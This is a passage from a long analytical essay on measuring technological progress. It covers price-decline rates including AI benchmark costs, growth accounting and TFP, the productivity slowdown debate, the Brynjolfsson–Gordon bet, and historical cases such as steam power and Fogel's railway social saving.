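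These rates are predictions, since nobody has performance records for all 1,757 technologies. Singh and colleagues inferred each rate from how central a technology's patents are in the citation network, a method that earlier work had checked against about thirty technologies with measured performance. The ranking is probably more reliable than the individual rates. It suggests that the technologies people point to as evidence of rapid progress, such as chips and software, belong to a small and unusual minority.

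In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used data on actual costs to model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. In this model, cost changes by an average percentage each year, plus a random shock whose effect persists. They tested the model by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with later costs, and found that the errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the model implied. Our World in Data (2025) publishes their data on 66 technologies, including solar panels, nuclear power and DNA sequencing.

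In the simplest version of the model, if yearly shocks have variance K² and a forecaster has *m* years of data, the error in a forecast τ years ahead has a variance of about K²(τ + τ²/*m*). The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true trend. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 13.3K² with 30 years of data and 43.3K² with three, so the range of likely outcomes on a logarithmic scale is about 1.8 times as wide with the shorter record.

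Some technologies improve in sudden jumps rather than gradually. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce it. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* found ten events that clearly produced jumps of more than a hundred years of progress on at least one measure. One was the atomic bomb, which AI Impacts estimates was worth about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per kilogram of explosive.

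A calculation with round numbers gives the same figure. Gunpowder, which dates from about the ninth century, is about half as powerful as TNT by weight, and the best chemical explosives of the early 1940s were about 1.7 times as powerful as TNT. That is a 3.4-fold gain in 1,100 years, or 0.11% a year. The Nagasaki bomb released about 4,500 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT, roughly 2,600 times the figure for the best chemical explosives. At 0.11% a year, a gain of that size would take about 7,000 years.

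The size of the jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends heavily on how slow that progress was. If explosives had been improving by 1% a year, the same bomb would have been a jump of about 800 years. Extending the old trend in absolute amounts instead gives about four million years. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so the bomb was a break in performance but perhaps not in cost.

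### The price of a benchmark score

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied the fixed-service method to language models. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) treats a given score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for AI models, as the constant service. Its price is the cost of running the cheapest model that reaches that score. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, this price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the original price is left after a year (0.53⁴), a 13-fold fall.

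*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Scoring 75% cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025. Less than 18 months later, another model brought the cost down to 0.04 cents. This 725-fold fall is roughly 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

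They also calculate that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity in the century to 1973. These multiples compare logarithmic rates. The natural logarithm of AI's 13-fold yearly price fall is about 2.56, and dividing it by 18 gives 0.14, which corresponds to a price fall of about 13% a year for batteries. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports from Epoch's chart that battery prices fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which is also about 13% a year.

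| Technology | Logarithmic rate per year | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2.56 | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 0.64 | 47% |
| Computing | 0.43 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 0.14 | 13% |
| Electricity | 0.05 | 5% |

"18 times faster" therefore means that AI prices fall by the same proportion in one year as battery prices do in about 18. Dividing the percentages in the last column gives a ratio of only about seven, because 92% is about seven times 13%.

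### Testing the comparison

Roodman compares about three years of good data on AI, plus coarser evidence back to late 2021, with decades of data on the other technologies. Any long record averages good years with bad ones. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7.1 million in October 2007 to $340,000 a year later, a 21-fold drop that was faster than AI's yearly average. By October 2010 it was about $29,000, an average drop of a little over sixfold a year over the three years. AI still improved faster than sequencing did in its best three years, but by a factor of 1.4 in logarithmic terms instead of four.

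The rate also depends on how new a capability is. In Epoch's data, the price of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later. The later decline is about a third as fast on the logarithmic scale that Roodman and Bye use for their other comparisons, though they call it half as fast. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins. Even at the slower rate, the price drops 4.7-fold a year, about 11 times as fast as battery prices on the same logarithmic scale. The record is short, though, so it covers mostly young capabilities and can't show how fast a ten-year-old one gets cheaper.

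Developers may train models to do well on well-known tests, in which case a given score would reflect less real ability over time. Tom's Hardware reports that prices fell faster on benchmarks without randomised questions, which is consistent with some tuning of this kind. Prices fell most slowly on game puzzles, by 7- to 10-fold a year, compared with 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. If tuning explains the whole difference, the lower range is the better estimate.

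A reader of Epoch's summary objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for some of the fall in prices. But the subsidy would have to keep multiplying to explain most of the trend. Prices that fall 13-fold a year fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If companies charged twice their running costs at the start and half at the end, that would account for a factor of four, and the underlying costs would still have fallen more than eightfold a year.

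Other estimates vary with the method. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open models, to limit the effects of competition on prices, and removed the gains from cheaper hardware. This left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attributed to better algorithms. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. These estimates differ too much to give any exact multiple much weight, but a several-fold fall each year looks secure, and every estimate is faster than the long-run rates of the older technologies.

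It is also less clear how much people save. Another reader pointed out that real work includes retries and a person who checks the result. If checking an answer costs $5, the fall from 30 cents to nearly nothing reduces the total by less than 6%. Users who want the best model also benefit less, because the price of last year's ability has collapsed while the newest has stayed expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 a task on one set of tests, compared with $3.14 for the previous version. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* adds that the cost of training leading models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

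### How quickly a technology spreads

People who can't get the technology don't benefit from these prices. Tsao and colleagues cite an estimate that two billion people had no grid electricity in 1999 and depended largely on kerosene lamps. Those people paid about $600 for a million lumen-hours, more than the average price in Britain in 1900.

Forecasters can measure a technology's spread in people or as a share of the population, and the two measures may show opposite trends. In 1900, almost none of the world's 1.6 billion people had electricity at home. By 1999, more people lacked it than in 1900, but their share of the population had fallen from nearly all to a third.

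Whether forecasters count households or measure the share of households also changes which technology appears to have spread faster. Television went from about 4 million American households in 1950 to 46 million in 1960, or from 9% to 87%. Home internet access went from about 18 million households in 1997 to 73 million in 2007, or from 18% to 62%. The internet gained more households (55 million against 42 million), but television gained 78 percentage points and the internet only 44. Counting users favours recent technologies because the population is larger. The share is usually better for comparing eras because it shows how likely an ordinary person was to be affected.

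The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022, though some may have tried it only once. Commentators widely described this as a record. But 100 million people were about 1.2% of the world's population, compared with 6% in 1900. ChatGPT also spread over phones and computers that people already owned, whereas a family in 1950 had to buy a television set.

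The starting date also affects how fast a technology appears to spread. About half of American homes had a television by 1954, which was 28 years after John Logie Baird's public demonstration in London but only four years after televisions reached 9% of households. The spread therefore looks much faster when measured from the first mass sales than from invention.

Once nearly everyone has a technology, the number of users can't rise much further, but the amount each person uses can. Most British households in 1800 presumably had some artificial light, if only from a few candles. By 2000, according to Fouquet and Pearson, the British used 6,500 times as much light per person as in 1800.

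## Measuring the whole economy: productivity by era

Light, nails and computing each make up less than 1% of spending, so we can learn little about an era as a whole from even an exact price series for one of them. Productivity accounts are meant to cover everything a country produces. They give a single growth rate for each period, so eras are easy to compare. But economists can't observe technology's part in that growth, so they calculate it by subtracting the other contributions they can measure.

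### Growth accounting

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, while TFP also allows for the buildings, machines and software that people work with. Economists calculate TFP from the equation that Philippon uses, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), with Y for output, A for TFP, K for capital and L for hours. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so when changes are small the growth rates add up:

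growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

Statistical agencies publish figures for output, capital and hours. Rearranging the equation gives the missing term:

growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

The weight α is capital's share of national income, assuming firms pay for capital and labour according to what each adds to output.

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, and α is 0.3. Capital and labour together account for 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1, or 1.9 points, so TFP growth is 1.1%. Labour productivity grows by 2%, the difference between output growth and hours growth. TFP growth accounts for 1.1 points of that, and the other 0.9 comes from *capital deepening*, the growth of capital per hour worked. For 2018, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output in American private business rose by 3.5% and combined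 inputs by 2.5%, so TFP grew by 1.0%.

In 1956 the economist Moses Abramovitz called this remainder a "measure of our ignorance." Because TFP is a remainder, it includes any errors in the other terms. If statisticians in the example had missed half a percentage point of output growth, true TFP growth would be 1.6% instead of 1.1%. Setting α at 0.4 would lower the original 1.1% to 0.8%. TFP also includes changes that have little to do with invention, such as better management, workers leaving small farms for factories, or new regulations.

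The business cycle also affects TFP. American TFP fell by 3.3% in 1982, according to the official series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database (*Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). A recession had left machines idle, but the accounts still counted them as capital, so measured productivity fell without any loss of technical knowledge. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) notes that economists can adjust, imperfectly, for idle capacity, the quality of labour and capital, and intangible assets. TFP is therefore close to useless as a measure of technology over one year, but more informative over several decades, when booms and recessions partly cancel out.

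TFP also excludes some technical progress. When a company buys a better machine and statisticians record it as more capital, part of the improvement appears under capital deepening.

### Gordon's century

Robert Gordon used these accounts to produce the best-known ranking of American eras. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon (2016) reports that output per hour grew by 1.50% a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Education and capital deepening contributed about the same amount in each period, so nearly all the difference comes from TFP. His book puts TFP growth at 1.89% a year in the middle period and 0.64% in the last. In *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, Gordon (2018) divides the slowdown into two steps. Output per hour grew by 1.75% a year from 1970 to 2006 and by 0.97% a year in the following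 decade.

These periods put the fastest growth in the middle of the century, so both halves include part of it. If growth was steady within each of Gordon's periods, output per hour rose about 3.1-fold from 1900 to 1950 (2.3% a year) and 2.9-fold from 1950 to 2000 (2.2% a year). In absolute terms, the second half added almost three times as much output per hour as the first. Gordon's figures are strong evidence that productivity grew faster in 1920–1970 than in the decades on either side, but they give almost no reason to rank 1900–1950 above 1950–2000.

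The official TFP series runs from 1948 to 2025, with the 2017 level set at 100. The rates below follow from its yearly values.

| Period | Yearly growth of TFP | Yearly gain in index points |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 1.9% | 1.1 |
| 1973–1995 | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 1995–2005 | 1.5% | 1.3 |
| 2005–2019 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 1.1 |

Philippon's argument that TFP grows by constant amounts can explain a gradual fall in percentage growth, but not these figures, because the yearly gain fell by about four-fifths after 1973 even in absolute terms. The decade from 1995 ranks above the post-war boom in absolute gains and below it in percentage growth, but the slumps after 1973 and 2005 appear on both measures.

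Gordon attributes the long rise and fall to the kinds of inventions behind it. The main inventions of the late nineteenth century, especially electricity and the internal combustion engine, took about a hundred years to have their full effect, through follow-up inventions such as air conditioning, home appliances and motorways. After 1970, he argues, progress continued mainly in entertainment, communication and information, and slowed in food, clothing, housing, transport and health.

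Gordon adds that many of the earlier gains could happen only once. Like Thiel, he cites travel, which sped up from horses and sailing ships to the Boeing 707 of 1958 and then stopped getting faster. His other examples are heating and cooling homes to a comfortable temperature all year round, replacing outhouses with bathrooms, clearing horses from city streets and moving a rural population into towns. In his 2012 paper, he illustrates what might follow with a deliberately provocative curve. American income per head took 28 years to double from 1929 and 31 years to double from 1957. On his curve, it would not quite double between 2007 and 2100.

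The argument is convincing for each improvement taken alone. Once every home in a country has running water, that source of growth is used up. But the same is true of every invention, including those behind the rapid growth from 1920 to 1970. The end of old gains implies a slowdown only if new ones of similar size fail to replace them, and a list of completed improvements doesn't show whether they will.

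Gordon's account of the timing also gives inventions a smaller role than his thesis suggests. TFP rose sharply between 1929 and 1950, and he credits part of this to unions, higher wages and shorter hours in the 1930s, and to what factories learned from wartime production. The number of machine tools in American industry doubled between 1940 and 1945, largely with government money. Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian, disputes this explanation and points out that private research and publications about new technology declined during the war. Gordon's explanation would mean that politics and war contributed a good deal to the best twenty years of TFP growth, but if Crafts is right, the cause of that growth is less certain than its rate.

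### Energy per head

American energy use per person rose by more than half between 1950 and 1973, levelled off at about the same time as productivity, and is now about a fifth below its 1973 level. J. Storrs Hall, in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, calls the long climb the "Henry Adams curve", after the historian who extrapolated from trends in coal, and blames its flattening for the absence of many predicted machines. Energy use per person needs no price index, because a joule was the same in 1900 as in 2000. It is also relevant because fast aircraft, cheap desalination and flying cars would all need a lot of energy.

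The usual objection to measuring progress by energy use is that people want light, warmth and transport, not energy itself. A lamp that gives the same light for a fifth of the power is an improvement, yet it lowers energy use. American output per head has more than doubled since 1973 while energy use per head has fallen, so each dollar of output now takes about a third as much energy as in 1973. Some of that saving came from importing steel and other energy-intensive goods instead of making them, but much of it came from better engines, furnaces, buildings and lamps.

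So flat energy use alone doesn't show that technology stalled. But this doesn't fully answer Hall's point, because efficiency was also improving before 1973, and in those years people used the savings to do so much more that total energy use still rose. Then oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74 and rose steeply again in 1979. The flattening fits Gordon's view that progress moved from heavy physical tasks to information, but it could also be a response to expensive fuel, and the timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

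### Could the slowdown be a measurement error?

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, reports that labour productivity grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Many technologists find the figures for the years since 2004 hard to believe, since that period brought the smartphone and social media. Equitable Growth's *Why the mismeasurement explanation for the U.S. productivity slowdown misses the mark* describes the argument that official statistics missed the gains. Internet searches can make people much more productive, but users pay nothing for them, so most of their value never enters GDP. Others point to improvements in phones and other devices that price indexes may have missed, as they missed improvements in lamps.

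Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested this by asking how large the error would have to be. Without the 1.5-point drop in annual growth over those eleven years, output would have been about 18% higher. American GDP was about $18 trillion in 2015, so the missing output was roughly $3 trillion a year, or about $9,200 per person. Free digital services would have to provide that much unrecorded value each year, on top of whatever the accounts were already missing in 2004.

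Syverson (2017) tested in four ways whether unmeasured gains from digital goods could explain the productivity slowdown. First, productivity slowed in dozens of countries, but the slowdown was no worse in those that made or used the most information technology, as it should have been if this explanation were right. Second, the largest estimate he found of the value of internet-related technology to its users was less than a third of the output lost to the slowdown. Third, for hidden gains to account for even a modest part of that loss, the industries that make digital products would need to have grown several times as fast as recorded. Fourth, he considered whether companies were paying people to make things that they then gave away. That would make national income exceed recorded output, which it did, but the discrepancy began before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits, not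 wages.

*Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) examines when the measurement errors occurred, because a constant error can't cause a slowdown. If official figures had understated growth by half a point every year, true growth would have been 3.3% in the first of Syverson's two periods and 1.8% in the second, still a fall of 1.5 points. The paper finds that official figures did understate progress in computers and related equipment, but that this mattered more in 1995–2004, when America made more of that equipment itself. Correcting the error therefore makes the slowdown in labour productivity larger.

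They treat free services separately. Someone who uses a free map to find a beach on a day off is better off, but no business has produced more per hour. Such benefits belong in a measure of well-being, not business productivity, and available estimates suggest they are too small to make up for the slower growth.

The national accounts also missed gains in earlier decades. Radio and television programmes were free to anyone with a set. The United States had no consumer price index for cars before 1936, so the accounts missed much of the improvement from the Model T onwards, just as they missed most of the fall in the price of light. Gordon argues that the omissions were larger before 1970 because they included clean water, indoor bathrooms and better infant survival. Crafts found that including the value of falling death rates tripled the growth of American income per head in both 1900–1929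 and 1929–1950.

This evidence is persuasive about the slowdown after 2004, where the periods are close together and the amounts are known. It is less conclusive over a century, because nobody has a complete list of the unrecorded gains in each era and Crafts's result depends on the price he puts on a year of life. Still, the known omissions are larger for the earlier decades, so better accounts would probably widen the lead of 1920–1970 over the years since.

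### The computer and the dynamo

Another defence of recent technology is that the figures are right but the gains take time to appear. In 1987 Robert Solow, the economist who had established growth accounting thirty years earlier, wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies had been buying computers for decades while productivity growth stayed low, a pattern economists called the Solow paradox. The paradox seemed to be resolved after 1995, when productivity growth jumped to 2.8% a year, but it later returned.

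The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in a 1990 paper comparing the computer with the dynamo. Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Factory owners had working steam engines and little reason to scrap them. Those who switched usually replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and they saved little more than fuel.

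The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then lay out a single-storey plant in the order of the work, rather than crowd machines around a central shaft in a building several storeys high, and they could stop one machine for repairs without stopping the rest. This required new buildings and people who knew how to design and run them. TFP growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David linked about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

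His history also suggests a possible explanation for the slow growth in Gordon's figures from 1890 to 1920, when electricity and cars were arriving. Gordon suspects errors in the data for some of those years, but a long delay before the new technologies raised productivity would produce the same pattern.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, apply the idea to AI. They consider four explanations for slow growth amid impressive technology: the hopes are false, statistics miss the gains, a few winners capture the gains while others waste effort competing for them, or the gains take time to arrive. They think delay is the most important explanation. A general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, needs much complementary investment before it raises productivity.

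Their later work on the "productivity J-curve" describes how this distorts the statistics. Suppose an economy uses 100 hours of work to produce 100 units of output. People then move 4 of those hours into retraining staff and redesigning procedures around a new technology. Recorded output falls to 96 while hours stay at 100, so labour productivity appears to drop by 4%, because the accounts don't record the reorganisation as output even though it is valuable. Later everyone returns to ordinary production, the new procedures take effect, and output reaches 106. Productivity now appears to have jumped by about 10%, though it is only 6% above its starting point.

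The official figures are therefore too low at first and too high later. The same researchers estimate that if this kind of hidden investment in computers and software were counted, American TFP in 2017 would be about 16% above the official level.

### Delayed or small?

In its early years, a technology with large delayed effects looks the same in the national accounts as one with small effects. If someone explains every disappointing figure by saying that the gains haven't arrived yet, no data could refute the explanation. The dynamo is also a selected example, because people remember it for eventually raising productivity and rarely cite technologies whose expected gains never came. Syverson, who helped develop the J-curve, acknowledges in *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (2018) that some past technologies have certainly disappointed.

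Company-level evidence can help show whether the effects on productivity are delayed or just small. If they are delayed, companies should be spending heavily on training, software and reorganisation, and those that started first should be pulling ahead of their competitors. If they are small, early adopters should find a few suitable tasks and make a modest gain, and their productivity should then level off while adoption elsewhere is still rising.

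Even large productivity gains from AI may be hard to detect in national figures if they affect few working hours. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford found customer service agents became up to 34% more productive when they started using a language model. A gain of that size across 3% of all working hours would raise national output per hour by only about 1%. Spread over three years, that is about a third of a point annually, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. The useful figures to watch are therefore the share of working hours in which people use AI and the time it saves them after they check and correct its output. If both rise for several years and national productivity doesn't, a delay in AI's effects becomes a much less plausible explanation.

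A new technology can raise growth temporarily or for decades. A labour-saving device such as the light bulb raises growth while people are adopting it, and growth returns to normal once everybody has one. Electric power kept leading to new products and methods, so growth stayed high for decades. The computer boom of 1995–2004 began after a long delay, as David's theory would suggest, but lasted only about ten years. A few years of higher growth from AI would be evidence that its effects aren't negligible, but wouldn't show whether the boost was temporary or lasting.

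### The bet on the 2020s

Brynjolfsson and Gordon have a bet on the website Long Bets about labour productivity growth in American private nonfarm business. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* quotes the bet in full. Brynjolfsson wins if growth averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Otherwise, Gordon wins. The stake is $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that the bet is more about reputation.

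Gordon pointed out that productivity growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, so his opponent, Brynjolfsson, needed it to accelerate by more than 60%. Syverson (2026) puts growth in that decade at about 1.5%, which makes the target look less ambitious. Brynjolfsson argued that AI was a general-purpose technology that would affect almost every industry, but warned that productivity might dip before it rose.

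Gordon is well behind in the bet. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the latest official figures, which show that nonfarm business productivity grew by 2.2% a year from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. These figures start one quarter before the bet and cover a slightly broader sector. Given that growth so far, Gordon can win only if growth averages less than about 1% a year from then until the end of 2029, so a return to the previous cycle's 1.5% would not be enough.

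Revisions could still make the contest closer. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the average for the current cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. If a later revision took it back to 2.0%, Gordon would need growth below about 1.4%. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that, after the productivity figures came out, the government raised its estimate of annualised third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. This newest revision would raise the average, but only by a few hundredths of a point, because the average covers nearly seven years.

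Productivity growth is also hard to predict from its own past. The Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* tested forecasts that assumed growth over the next five years would match past growth. For nonfarm business, forecasts based on the last ten years missed by an average of 0.87 percentage points, and those based on only the last year missed by 1.25. A fall from 2.2% to below 1% would be larger than the 0.87-point average error but not extraordinary. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning in August 2026. That looks low given his lead, but a forecast from so few people is a weak guide.

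### AI in the current figures

Whether AI is responsible for this growth is a separate dispute, centred on 2025. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Ma (2026) describes his reasoning in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more. Brynjolfsson concluded that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", but cautioned that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm this.

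Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* reports the official figures that followed. Productivity rose by 2.8% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, but its average for 2025 was only 2.2% above its average for 2024. Brynjolfsson's figure is close to the first, and sceptics can cite the second. Neither suggests a sudden break, since Marketplace had already reported growth of 2.7% for 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

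TFP gives more support to the sceptics. In FRED's series it grew by 0.8% in 2025, well under half the rise in labour productivity. Most of the remaining rise presumably came from capital deepening, in a year when companies were spending heavily on data centres. More servers raise output per worker even if nobody has found a better way of using them. RAND warns that a temporary surge in investment can raise labour productivity and give a misleading signal about the long run.

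The apparent effect of ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022, depends heavily on the starting year. TFP grew by 1.3% a year from 2022 to 2025, but from a low base, because it had fallen by 1.1% in 2022. From 2021 to 2025 it grew by 0.7% a year, only slightly faster than the 0.5% of 2005–2019. Three or four annual figures are too few to show either that productivity growth has taken off or that it has failed to.

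Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve are similarly cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judge that AI has had small effects on aggregate productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They report that most companies still use it lightly or not at all. But they think AI is likely to have large and persistent effects eventually, so they are closer to Brynjolfsson on the future than on the present. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, updated Solow's remark in February, saying that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

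Some evidence from individual industries is more favourable. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in American information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and inferred that AI was contributing a great deal. Those industries were among the first to adopt AI, so a delayed effect should appear there first. Brown acknowledged that they had hired too many people during the pandemic, but pointed out that the job cuts had continued as business boomed.

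Daniel Rock, who helped develop the J-curve, expects Brynjolfsson to win the bet. But he thinks any effect of AI in today's statistics probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is still too new to show up. If so, Brynjolfsson could win before generative AI, which now dominates the debate, has had much effect. He could also win because of data-centre construction or changes in the workforce after the pandemic, since the terms don't say where the growth has to come from.

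## Telling transformative technologies from incremental ones

Productivity accounts give a growth rate for a whole economy, but they don't show how much of that growth came from any one invention. Arguments about AI often depend on comparing the effects of different technologies, with some people expecting another internet and others another industrial revolution. To judge between these views, a forecaster needs a definition of a transformative technology and a way to measure how much difference a technology made.

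### Novelty, breadth and lasting change

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, divides inventions into macroinventions and microinventions. In SoBrief's summary of his 1990 book *The Lever of Riches*, macroinventions are radical breakthroughs and microinventions are incremental improvements to existing technologies.

Mokyr classifies inventions by their novelty, which may not match their effects. The hot-air balloon of 1783 was as novel as any invention of its century but changed few people's lives. The shipping container was a plain steel box, yet it made world trade far cheaper. Mokyr credits small improvements with most gains in productivity, but thinks they would run into diminishing returns without an occasional breakthrough to build on.

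The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who developed the idea of a general-purpose technology in the 1990s, looked at how widely a technology spreads, how much it keeps improving and what other innovations it leads to. A general-purpose technology may look unimpressive when it is new, and people can recognise it with confidence only after it has spread.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a technology with few uses can still be transformative. Nuclear weapons, for example, permanently changed relations between great powers. They therefore propose three levels of transformative change. A *narrowly transformative* technology changes one part of society, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. A *transformative* one changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. *Radically transformative*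 change is as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and shows up as a break in long-run measures of human welfare.

At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Abolishing electricity today, for example, would probably kill a great many people. But irreversible changes can also be trivial, such as the adoption of the QWERTY keyboard, which has survived since the 1870s although other layouts may be better.

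Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define these levels by a technology's *potential* to cause change, so an AI system could qualify as radically transformative without having changed anything. This makes the levels more useful for organising a discussion than for settling a forecast. The researchers also acknowledge that no single technology clearly caused a change as large as the industrial revolution, which seems to have come from a cluster of technologies and other social factors. Comparing AI with the industrial revolution is therefore fair only if AI also counts as a cluster. They suggest it might, since it includes language processing, computer vision and robotics.

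### Steam as a series of improvements

A transformative technology can develop mostly through incremental improvements, as steam power did. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, which pumped water out of mines, was the radical departure. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that Newcomen engines burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour, while James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, needed 12.5 pounds. High-pressure engines reduced this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century, and very high-pressure engines to 2 pounds early in the twentieth.

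Watt's engine saved the most coal, 17.5 of the 28 pounds. But each of the three improvements cut coal use by a factor of about 2.5, so Watt's famous engine accounts for only about a third of the 15-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

Later gains in steam engines combined many smaller ones. High-pressure engines first proved worthwhile in the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive. They became economical in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Engineers worked much harder on them after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved fuel.

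Steam power spread as it became cheaper. In 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent, British steam engines supplied 160,000 horsepower, only as much as water power did. They supplied about 2 million in 1870 and almost 10 million in 1907. Someone who followed the industry closely would have seen better valves and stronger boilers in most years, but perhaps no single year when the change looked transformative.

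### What America would have lost without railways

The spread of a technology doesn't show how much people would have lost without it. American historians once regarded the railway as indispensable to their country's growth, and it had clearly succeeded. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as railways, but by 1889 railways carried five times as much as boats. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, objected that a small difference in price could have caused this shift if the two services were close substitutes, so the railways' importance depended on how much cheaper they were.

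Robert Fogel, an economic historian who later won a Nobel Prize, measured this with what he called the *social saving*:

social saving = cost of moving the same goods without railways − actual cost

Fogel calculated it for farm products shipped in 1890. Lance Davis, another economic historian, explains the method in a review of Fogel's 1964 book. For long-distance trade, Fogel estimated how much wheat, corn, beef and pork Midwestern cities sent to the East and South. He compared the cost of shipping by rail and by water on 30 of the 825 possible routes. He added to the water rates the cost of lost cargo, extra loading, slower journeys and canals that froze in winter.

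The saving from railways came to 0.6% of national output. Davis notes that it would have been only 1.3% even if the railways had carried everything free. For shorter journeys, such as from farms to local markets, Fogel estimated savings of 1.0% and 1.2%, after allowing for the extra canals and better roads Americans could have built instead.

According to Davis, Fogel showed that without railways, Americans would have reached the income per head of January 1, 1890 three months later, by March 31. That delay looks too short for the figures above. If income per head was growing by 2% a year, three months of growth would add about 0.5%, which is close to the long-distance saving alone. Making up both savings, which total 1.6% to 1.8%, would have taken about ten months. Even that is a short delay for a technology that many historians had thought essential.

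The main criticism is that Fogel changed the cost of transport while holding most of the economy constant. He assumed that water rates would have stayed the same, but if all the railways' freight in 1889 had gone by water, boats would have carried about six times their actual load. Crowding might have raised canal rates, though Davis suggests that larger canals might have lowered them. Cheap transport may also have encouraged companies to build bigger factories and serve a national market, and the social saving leaves out such effects. These figures also exclude passengers, coal and manufactured goods.

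Fogel pointed to an error in the opposite direction. His calculation had the same goods travelling between the same cities with or without railways, but without them people would have grown and traded different things in different places. His figures are good evidence that the farm trade could have continued without railways, but weaker evidence about the whole economy.

The social saving test also depends on which substitutes remain available. Suppose sending a load costs $10 by rail, $11 by canal and $50 by wagon. Losing only the railway would cost the shipper $1 more, and losing only the canal would cost nothing more because the railway is cheaper. Losing both would cost $40 more. Testing one technology at a time would credit railways and canals with a total saving of $1, although together they save $40. A small social saving may therefore mean only that people had already invented something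 nearly as good.

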